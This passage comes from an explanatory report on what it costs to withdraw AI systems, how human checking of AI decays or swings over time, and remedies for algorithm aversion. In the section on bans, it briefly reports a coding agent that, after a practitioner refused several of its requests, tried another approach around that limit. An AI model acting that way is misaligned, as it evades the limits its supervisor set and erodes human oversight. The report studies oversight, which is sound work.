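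- *COMPOSER*, at two emergency departments in San Diego. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared patients before and after its introduction, 6,217 in all. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a later paper on the same model, deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 17% relative to the earlier rate. Here the comparison is the right one, with the system against without it, but anything else that changed over the same two years could have contributed. The "before" period also began in January 2021, during a severe wave of covid in California.

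If the 17% figure were right and carried over to a hospital where 50 patients a year die of sepsis, refusing COMPOSER because of Epic's failure would lead to eight or nine preventable deaths a year. Both conditions are doubtful, but a hospital should still want to find out whether they hold. Epic's bad result is very weak evidence about a model that another team built from different data.

Epic's own second attempt makes the same point. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the old and new versions side by side at four health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, the new one was better everywhere:

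| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest of four sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

A hospital that permanently rejected Epic's model in 2021 would therefore be judging the current version by a much weaker one. Even with the new version, at least 74% of the patients flagged never develop sepsis. The comparison also leaves out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, those that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score then. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't test whether patients were more likely to survive.

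Results for the same product also vary a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC in earlier tests of the old version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Whether the model failed or succeeded elsewhere, a hospital has reason to test it on its own patients.

Many hospitals have made the opposite mistake. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version, four years after the bad result and three years after Epic released a better one.

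### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Evidence on the cost of withdrawing driverless cars is limited, because nobody seems to have measured what people did instead when a company's cars were withdrawn.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off when the computer was driving, and the human operator had been watching a show on her phone. After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months.

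That pause probably did little harm in the short run. The cars were test vehicles with people at the wheel, so they weren't yet replacing human driving, and the investigation exposed faults that would have stayed on the road if testing had continued for another nine months. American drivers at the time averaged about one death per 90 million miles. Uber's cars had driven only a few million, so a death that early was fairly strong evidence of a problem. The pause might have done significant harm if it delayed the arrival of safe driverless cars, but crash records can't be used to measure that.

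Cruise was different because its cars carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. It stopped its whole fleet after the accident of October 2023, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024. If Cruise's cars had far fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven taxis, and if its passengers went back to human drivers, the suspension caused some accidents. But some passengers will have taken a Waymo or a bus instead.

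The harm from withdrawing robotaxis depends on how people travel instead. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 20 crashes with serious injuries per 100 million miles and robotaxis have 3. Withdrawing robotaxis for 100 million miles leads to 17 more serious crashes if people drive all of those miles themselves. If they drive only half and take the train or stay at home for the rest, there are 10 serious crashes instead of 3, an increase of 7.

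The ratio in that example is close to what Waymo's researchers have reported. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. The researchers were evaluating their own company, and the result rests on a small number of serious crashes. Any comparison with human drivers also depends on how many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo's cars had driven nearly five times as far by June 2026, but that is still too few miles to judge their effect on deaths.

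Neither Waymo's record nor Cruise's accident can show how safe the other company's cars were. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue, which limited the harm from the suspension because passengers who lost Cruise's driverless service could still use Waymo's. If the state had banned all driverless cars in 2023, it would also have lost whatever safety benefit Waymo's cars have provided since.

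### Japan's nuclear plants

Outside AI, a death toll has been attributed to Japan's withdrawal from nuclear power. Japan shut down all its nuclear plants within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Imported fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

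Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that higher prices led people to use less energy, which left some of them cold and increased deaths in very cold weather. They concluded that the additional deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

A later brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compares deaths from higher prices with those from radiation and the evacuation. No death could yet be attributed directly to radiation, but projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation killed an estimated 1,232 people. The brief says that deaths from higher prices "likely" passed the combined figure within four years, if the estimates hold for the whole country. The main weakness is that the researchers had to extend their results to places they hadn't studied.

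Nine-tenths of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a response. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, and counting all of its deaths against the accident makes the case against the shutdown harder to prove. But most of the estimated deaths in the whole episode still came from responses to the danger.

Nuclear power differs from AI in several ways that limit the comparison. Abandoning nuclear power did harm by raising the price of electricity, which everyone needs. Dropping a sepsis alert or a screening tool affects far fewer people and usually returns them to a method that worked tolerably before. Countries also had decades of data on the effects of burning fossil fuels, whereas the replacement for an AI system is often a human process that nobody has measured.

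The study's most important limitation is that Neidell and colleagues didn't estimate the risk of another nuclear accident, which Japan closed the plants to avoid. Deaths from cold happen every winter and show up in the statistics, but a second meltdown might happen only once in a century, so four years without one doesn't show that there was no risk. The finding shows that the shutdown did serious harm, but whether it did more harm than good depends on that risk.

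### Harms that never happened

Studies of AI withdrawals have the same problem. Suppose a withdrawn system had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. Withdrawing it saves five lives on average, but 199 times out of 200 a researcher who looks back will find that it saved nobody. If the withdrawal also caused two deaths, the researcher would find those, and the decision would look like an overcorrection even though it was right. People who favor bans can make the opposite mistake just as easily, because they can credit any withdrawal with preventing a disaster and no data will contradict them.

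For more frequent harms, the gap is partly due to what researchers chose to count. Hospital records can show that Colorado's tool protected children from injury, but not what an investigation is like for an innocent family. Similarly, GitHub data can't show whether Italy's authority kept a child's conversations private.

Withdrawal can also improve the system that comes back. OpenAI made changes to end the Italian ban, and Epic's second sepsis model addressed faults that outside researchers had found in the first. A comparison limited to the weeks of a ban includes the lost work but not the better product, which may help people for years. It can also miss slow losses, such as the projects that agencies never start because they saw what happened to someone else's.

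The cases with good data are also unrepresentative. Italy's ban is easy to study because it was abrupt, short and confined to one country, and those features probably limited the losses it caused. When an agency quietly lets a contract lapse, or never replaces a tool it dropped, nobody keeps the records needed for a comparison.

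## Do swings leave oversight worse than steady skepticism?

Withdrawing a system can cost a lot or almost nothing, depending on what replaces it. A separate worry is that people and institutions who go back and forth between heavy reliance and refusal catch fewer AI errors than those who stay moderately skeptical throughout. The argument has four premises:

1. While people trust a system, they check it too little.
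2. While they refuse it, oversight loses information, skill and sight of those who use AI anyway.
3. Alternating between trust and refusal does worse than a steady middle course.
4. People can keep up a steady middle course.

Researchers have good evidence that people often check AI output too little. They also have evidence of hidden AI use and weaker unaided skill, but no clear link between either and refusing to use AI. The claim that swings leave oversight worse than steady skepticism is mostly an inference, and it depends on how errors and checks work. People also may not be able to stay moderately skeptical for long, since several studies suggest that their checking fades.

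Steady skepticism means following the same rule for how much to check, even when the amount of checking varies. For example, a team is steady if it checks every output for a week after each software update and a tenth of outputs after that, because it changes its effort when the risk changes.

### Checking while trust is high

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

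Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The lower scores don't prove that they checked too little, because a doctor can check carefully and still miss a plausible error.

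Automation bias is weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine that did tested online workers with little stake in the answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), only 9.0% of a sample of the American public and 3.9% of a sample from West Point, the US military academy, showed automation bias by following incorrect advice. That experiment didn't measure how often people miss a problem because the AI fails to mention it.

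These experiments last minutes or hours, so they can't show whether checking declines with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven months of code review on GitHub, where a person usually has to approve a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Between the tenth of all reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%.

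Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the AI agents got better, reviewers would have found fewer faults, so they should have approved more of the agents' work and written fewer comments. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general but is consistent with both habit and better AI code. The best evidence for habit is that approvals of AI code rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, since better code should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

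Careful people can also check one thing and neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action by the agent without looking closely. Actions such as running a command or reading a file can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

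Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. We would expect the opposite if news of failures usually pushed people toward refusal. The heaviest users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, in which case the incidents may have had little effect on them.

### What employers lose sight of after a ban

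When people stop using a system, they also stop getting evidence about it, which is the hot stove effect described earlier. A ban can reduce the available information further if some people keep using AI secretly.

Many employees use AI that their employer hasn't approved, although estimates vary widely because surveys ask different questions:

- Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports on a 2026 survey of 6,000 employees for the computer maker Lenovo. Between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the control of their IT department.
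- In Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week.
- In a survey of 1,020 employees in May 2026, 76% used AI tools that they had found for themselves, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

Lenovo and Microsoft both sell products for managing workplace technology, so they have a commercial interest in making unmanaged AI look common. But Fortune (2025) reports similar findings from a study by MIT researchers, in which only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

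Unapproved use isn't always hidden. MarketingProfs describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 American workers in which 59% used unapproved AI tools, but 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Unapproved use isn't necessarily banned, either. In the survey of 1,020 employees, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of them may have been making up for what their employer didn't provide.

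*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned. This is the figure closest to the question, but it doesn't show whether bans increase hidden use, since some of these workers might have used personal accounts anyway. A before-and-after comparison would be better evidence. Italy's ban on ChatGPT allows a rough one, and interest in ways around the block jumped as soon as it began.

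A chatbot ban can reduce AI errors even if some employees evade it. Suppose 100 employees use an approved chatbot, and their employer catches half of its errors by reviewing the logs. As many errors get through as 50 unsupervised users would produce. A ban would therefore let fewer errors through if 40 employees secretly carried on with personal accounts, but more if 60 did.

In general, a ban lets more AI errors through only if the share of use that continues in secret is larger than the share of errors the employer used to miss. If the employer caught 80% of errors, a ban lets more through once more than 20% of use continues. If the employer never looked at the logs, a ban would not let more AI errors through, because there was no such oversight to lose. This calculation leaves out the mistakes people make when they go back to working by hand, which would count against the ban in both cases.

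### Losing the skill to work without AI

Someone who can't do a task without AI will struggle to tell when the AI does it badly, and will do worse if the AI becomes unavailable. The best-known medical evidence of people losing such skills comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for spotting growths called adenomas in late 2021. It compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5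 percentage points.

Critics have offered other explanations for the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening program, which allowed the centers to take more people from the waiting list. The patients may therefore have been different too. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other recorded differences, and the drop remained.

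The study's own figures give another reason for doubt. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Randomized trials have generally found that this kind of software increases detection. Something that affected all the patients in the later period, such as workload, could explain the low rates both with and without AI. So could a decline in the doctors' own searching that the AI only partly made up for.

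A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures show the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

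| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The change between the first and last phases could be due to chance in both groups. A small loss remains possible for the experienced doctors, because their data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

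Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may differ because of when the doctors were tested. The Polish centers switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so their doctors were still using AI regularly when they did their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors did their unaided work after the AI was gone. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working alone.

If so, reliance on AI, not refusal, causes the loss of unaided skill, and a sudden withdrawal exposes patients to that loss until their doctors regain the skill. People who refuse AI get plenty of practice at the task itself. They may lose practice at checking AI, including knowledge of the errors that current versions tend to make, but neither trial measured that.

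The Polish study also raises a problem for a popular remedy, scheduled practice with the AI switched off. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend such practice. They argue that doctors who use AI shift their skills to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the AI is missing or wrong. But the Polish doctors already did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI. If their skill really declined, working without AI about half the time didn't prevent it. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

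### Alternating compared with steady checking

Suppose a team has time to check half of an AI's outputs over a year. It can check half throughout the year, or nothing for six months and everything for the next six. Assume for now that it catches every error in the outputs it checks.

How the two plans compare depends on how the team chooses what to check. Suppose it can rank outputs by risk and checks the riskiest first. If the riskiest output is twice as likely as the average one to be wrong, and the risk falls evenly to zero for the safest, then checking a share *c* of the outputs misses a share (1 − *c*)² of the errors. Steadily checking half the outputs misses 25% of errors. Alternating between checking nothing and checking everything, each for half the year, misses 50%.

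Alternating does worse because the second half of each busy month's checks goes to fairly safe outputs, while in the lax months even the riskiest ones go unchecked. Under this formula, the additional share of errors missed equals the variance of the checking rate, so small swings do little harm. A team that alternates between checking 25% and 75% of outputs misses 31% of errors.

If the team can't tell which outputs are risky and checks outputs at random, it misses a share 1 − *c* of errors. Steady checking and alternation then both miss 50%.

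Alternation catches more errors than steady checking if some errors only show up under intensive checking. For example, software may treat two nearly identical applicants differently, which a checker can only notice by looking at both files. A team that checks a random half of the files sees both only a quarter of the time, so it misses 75% of these errors. If it instead checks no files for six months and every file for the next six, it misses 50%. Amsterdam's welfare model had a fault of this general kind, because nobody could have found its bias against a group by reading one application.

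All three plans in this table check half of the outputs over the year:

| Share of errors missed | Riskiest outputs first | Outputs picked at random | Errors visible only in pairs of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady checking of 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| half the year at 25%, half at 75% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| half the year at 0%, half at 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The case for steady checking is strongest where people can tell in advance which outputs are risky. Often nothing in a language model's answer shows that it is wrong, so choosing which answers to check is closer to picking at random. A team that faces both obvious mistakes and hidden patterns of error can combine a light daily check of risky outputs with an occasional full audit.

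When a team swings to refusing the AI rather than checking all its work, people have to do that work themselves. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases a year and gets 50 wrong. A team that steadily checks the riskiest half lets 12 or 13 errors through. A team that accepts everything for six months and then stops using the AI lets 25 through in the first six months, so it does worse even if people handle the other 500 cases perfectly. If people get 10% of those cases wrong, the total rises to 75 errors.

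With random checks, the steady team also lets through 25 errors, so the swinging team does worse by the number of mistakes people make in the months without AI. If errors can be spotted only by checking both files in a pair, the steady team lets through 37 or 38, and swinging is better if people working without AI would get fewer than 2.5% of cases wrong.

These examples assume that errors are spread evenly over the year. Suppose instead that a faulty update causes 90% of the year's errors within six months. A team that checks everything during those months and nothing in the rest of the year misses only 10% of errors, fewer than with steady checking. But if the team checks everything only after the developer has fixed the fault, it misses 90%. Overcorrection after a famous failure can easily come too late, because the publicity that alarms users also pushes the developer to make repairs.

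In Chung and Yang's drone experiment, the only direct comparison of people, those whose trust swung scored as well as those whose trust stayed steady. This doesn't support the claim that swings are harmful. But only 14 people were in the first group, and the experiment tracked swings in trust, so it doesn't show what happens when the amount of checking swings.

### Whether steady skepticism lasts

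The strongest objection to steady skepticism is that it may turn into routine approval. AI coding agents often ask for permission before they act, to keep a person involved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Requiring more checks than people will do can therefore result in no checks at all.

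Others keep approving by hand but pay less attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The paper notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If so, people can check less over time without becoming less skeptical.

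A gradual decline may also be harder to notice than a swing. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of AI code review, found that approval rates rose steadily. But it didn't find the decline in review language that its researchers had expected habituation to cause, so the evidence that reviewers had stopped thinking is incomplete. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) realized only later that they had been checking less.

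Steady skepticism that slowly decays can do as much damage as the swings it was supposed to avoid. Suppose a team starts by checking the riskiest half of outputs, but each month checks a tenth fewer than the month before. By the twelfth month it checks 16% of outputs and misses 71% of errors. Over the whole year it misses about 50%, the same as a team that alternates between checking nothing and checking everything. It does 40% less checking than the alternating team, so its missed errors reflect reduced effort and not merely badly used time.

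Other evidence suggests that decay isn't inevitable. The largest group in Chung and Yang's experiment kept their trust stable and checked about half of the 100 sites. However, they did so for only one session and learned the right answer after every site. Most people lack such feedback, and Jones and colleagues found that people without it hardly distinguished a reliable chatbot from one that was always wrong.

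People also sometimes have good reasons to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and accepted low-stakes outputs more readily. That is close to calibrated use if they judge the stakes correctly.

Experienced users may also replace one kind of oversight with another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer actions one by one and instead step in when something looks wrong.

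This may be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they catch. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if the users were no more vigilant. Interrupting the agent is also too late if it has already deleted the files.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes countering fatigue by rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. It also recommends regular unaided work to keep up the skill needed to judge the AI. Both measures have people alternate, but on a schedule that doesn't depend on the latest failure, and while some do other work, other staff can keep checking the AI. An organization may therefore need its members to alternate to keep its oversight steady.

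### Bans as a tool of oversight

Unlike checking, a ban doesn't rely on anyone's attention. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests from an agent, which then tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. Blocking its access to the files would have enforced the limit even if the supervisor was tired.

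Such a block, like the school filter in Los Angeles, only covers devices and accounts that the institution controls. Technical blocks work best when narrow, because an agent that can't open the payroll files is still useful for other work and gives people little reason to evade the rule.

Bans can also push developers to improve their products, as they did with ChatGPT in Italy and with Claude Fable 5. But in those cases the pressure came from governments that could close off one or more entire markets. A single hospital or school has much less influence unless it acts with others.

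The pressure also depends on what the developer expects. If an institution says which fault it wants fixed and how it will test the repair, the developer can get the ban lifted by fixing it. But the developer can just wait for the ban to end when institutions tend to drop bans as public attention fades, so a habit of swinging makes bans less useful as a threat.

A moratorium can give a hospital time to build checks. A hospital with no way of detecting an AI's errors can't yet practice steady skepticism, and pausing may be safer than relying on the system unchecked. The delay is worthwhile only if the hospital uses it to collect test cases, train reviewers or measure how well its staff do without the system.

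A lasting ban can be better than steady skepticism when people miss most of the AI's errors even after checking. Take the AI that gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and suppose reviewers notice only one in five of the errors they check. Checking the riskiest half of the cases then lets 42 or 43 errors through. If people working alone get 3% of cases wrong, refusing the AI leads to only 30 errors. The team that swings between unchecked use and refusal lets through 40, slightly fewer than the steady skeptics. The team should not use the AI until it can check the AI's work properly or the AI becomes more accurate.

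## What helps individuals use AI steadily

Using AI steadily means following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice, both before and after a failure. A remedy should make people more likely to follow an AI when it is right, less likely to follow it when it is wrong, or both. Many of the best-known remedies make people follow it more often whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, of which the AI is right on 70 and the person on 30. The person starts out following 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, then tries one of two remedies:

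| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right answers out of 100 | AI errors caught out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 70% | 50% | 64 | 15 |
| after a remedy that only raises use | 90% | 70% | 72 | 9 |
| after a remedy that improves judgment | 80% | 40% | 74 | 18 |

The two remedies produce nearly the same number of right answers, but after the one that only raises use, the person catches fewer of the AI's errors than before. That remedy would still look better in an experiment that measured only use.

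Most research on overcoming algorithm aversion looks at whether people use algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce the aversion. On average, the remedies made people more favorable to the algorithm by 0.23 standard deviations, so a random person who received one would be more favorable than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time. Changing the setting in which people interact with the algorithm worked better than changing the algorithm or the person. Its effect was 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that 56% to about 65%.

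These numbers measure how much aversion fell, not whether people's decisions became more accurate. Two of the remedies that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Either could make people more willing to use an algorithm, whether it is good or bad. So could presenting algorithms as the usual choice, which led Tariq and colleagues' participants to judge an algorithm's mistakes less harshly.

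### Letting people adjust the output

The best-known remedy is to let people change an algorithm's output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a sequel to their work on how people react to an algorithm's errors. Participants made 20 forecasts for money, choosing beforehand whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could adjust each one within a limit.

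Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task, predicting hourly bike rentals, and registered their plan in advance. Adjustable models were more popular in all four experiments:

| Task | People in the experiment | Chose a model they couldn't change | Chose a model they could adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| students' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
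| states' rank in air travel, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| students' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 or 5 percentiles), 68% (by up to 2) |
| bike rentals, online | 280 | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bikes) |

Two other replications support the original finding to different degrees. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found that changing an algorithm's output reduced aversion more than influencing its inputs did. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* compared control over the output with control over how researchers trained the model, and only partly confirmed the original finding.

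People who could adjust the model's forecasts usually made better ones, mainly because more of them used the model rather than because they corrected its mistakes. In the bike experiment, the average error was 128 bikes for people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 110 for those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 for a group who saw them and could change them freely. The model's own average error was about 80. Bohlen and colleagues note that 67 people who had seen the model's forecasts did better than the model, and suggest that these people had corrected its shortcomings. But about 165 people could change the forecasts, so only about 40% of them did better. Small random changes would improve on a model almost that often.

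People can also use a model more without making more accurate forecasts. In the air travel experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let one group change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. In this group 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change it, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate on average. Some people who chose the model made large changes to its forecasts and lost much of its advantage.

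In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested more directly whether people can correct an algorithm. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American students' test scores, choosing between advice from an algorithm and advice from another person. The two sources were equally accurate, and participants knew it. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, and the other could change it. Being able to change the advice raised the share of choices in favor of the algorithm from 66% to about 73%. It also raised people's confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, yet their average error grew from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

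People were slightly less likely to change the advice when it was badly wrong. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

The test was hard because participants had the same facts as the algorithm and never learned how accurate they had been. Many of the largest errors were probably for students whose scores nobody could have predicted from a short profile. People may do better when they have information the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that supply-chain experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error, but their small ones didn't.

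That finding shows a conflict between getting people to use a model and letting them oversee it. People were willing to use the model when they could adjust its output by up to 2 percentiles, which gave them a feeling of control but would not let them correct a serious mistake.

Being able to adjust a model also makes people react less to evidence about it. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to different ways of using the model for ten forecasts, then told them how far off the results were. Only those who could not change the model became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. The others' milder reaction prevents an overcorrection if the model is worth keeping, but makes them slower to notice if it is getting worse.

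### Showing that a system improves

People avoid algorithms partly because they believe that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, so researchers have tried showing them one that does. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, had 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call center. Most participants watched an adviser make eight practice forecasts before the one that counted. One version of the adviser was off by between 4% and 7% throughout. The other began with an error of 12% and improved until it was as accurate as the first. The researchers then measured the weight of advice in the final forecast, which is 100% if someone fully adopts the adviser's figure:

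| What people had seen of the adviser | Weight given to a human expert | Weight given to prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58% | 75% |
| eight forecasts, no improvement | 64% | 40% |
| eight forecasts, steady improvement | 55% | 64% |

People relied much more on the improving software than on the steady software, even though the improving software's average error in practice was larger (6.3% compared with 5.5%). This preference makes sense because the ninth forecast depends on how accurate the adviser has become. A reasonable guess is that the improving software's error would be about 4.5%, the same as its latest result, and the steady software's would be 5.5%.

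Those guesses also give a rough estimate of how much weight participants should have given each adviser. In a separate test, unaided people's forecasts were off by 5.5% on average. If a person's errors and the software's are unrelated, the best weight for the software is the square of the person's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. By this formula, the steady software should get 50% and the improving software about 60%. Participants gave them 40% and 64%, so the demonstration brought their reliance closer to the right level. They also gave the steady human expert 64%, well above the 50% justified by a record identical to the steady software's. The calculation is crude because people and software may well make similar errors, but it is some evidence that the remedy improved judgment.

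Other studies of the idea provide less evidence about judgment. Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, describes an experiment by Reich and colleagues in which people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to assess someone's personality. Without further information, 25% chose the algorithm. Among those shown that both had improved from 60% to 80% correct over a year, 66% did. The two records were identical, so they gave no reason to prefer either. Some of the difference may have come from learning that the algorithm was right most of the time, since the group with no information saw no success rates. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, likewise found among 905 people that the preference for humans shrank when both the humans and the algorithm improved.

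A label alone can have a similar effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people, which found that people used an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning". The label made more difference once the advice was accurate enough, which is a hopeful sign. But sellers can put the label on any product, even one that no longer changes after it goes on sale.

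Describing a system as machine learning may also backfire after a serious failure. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand when the algorithm that caused harm used machine learning or seemed humanlike. People may expect better forecasts from a system that learns, yet hold that ability against the company once the system has hurt someone.

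### Feedback and track records

Quick feedback is the best-supported way to both raise and lower people's reliance on AI. Without it, participants in Jones and colleagues' study hardly distinguished an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. With feedback, they learned how much to trust the chatbot in general, but not which of its answers to doubt.

A record of an assistant's accuracy can help people decide when to use it, not just whether to use it, if the record separates kinds of task. Suppose an assistant reads dates from 800 typed forms and 200 handwritten ones, getting 98% of the typed forms right and 58% of the handwritten ones. A clerk gets 88% of both right. Anyone who knows only that the assistant is right 90% of the time overall will give it all the forms and get 100 errors. Someone who knows the assistant's rate for each kind of form will give it the typed forms and leave the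 handwritten ones to the clerk, reducing the total to 40 errors.

A summary can also put one memorable failure into proportion. Participants in Leffrang and colleagues' experiment could see the adviser's average past error, which may be why one disastrous forecast didn't put them off. But the experiment doesn't establish that the display was the reason.

People need feedback on their own work too, since overconfidence is one reason they reject algorithms. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* cites research in which payment for accuracy and repeated feedback helped people judge their own abilities. Showing people only the AI's errors could easily make their overconfidence worse.

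Feedback misleads when it covers only some decisions. If a doctor learns whether the software was right only for patients she sends for a biopsy, she should also follow up a few of those she sends home against its advice, to check whether she was right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

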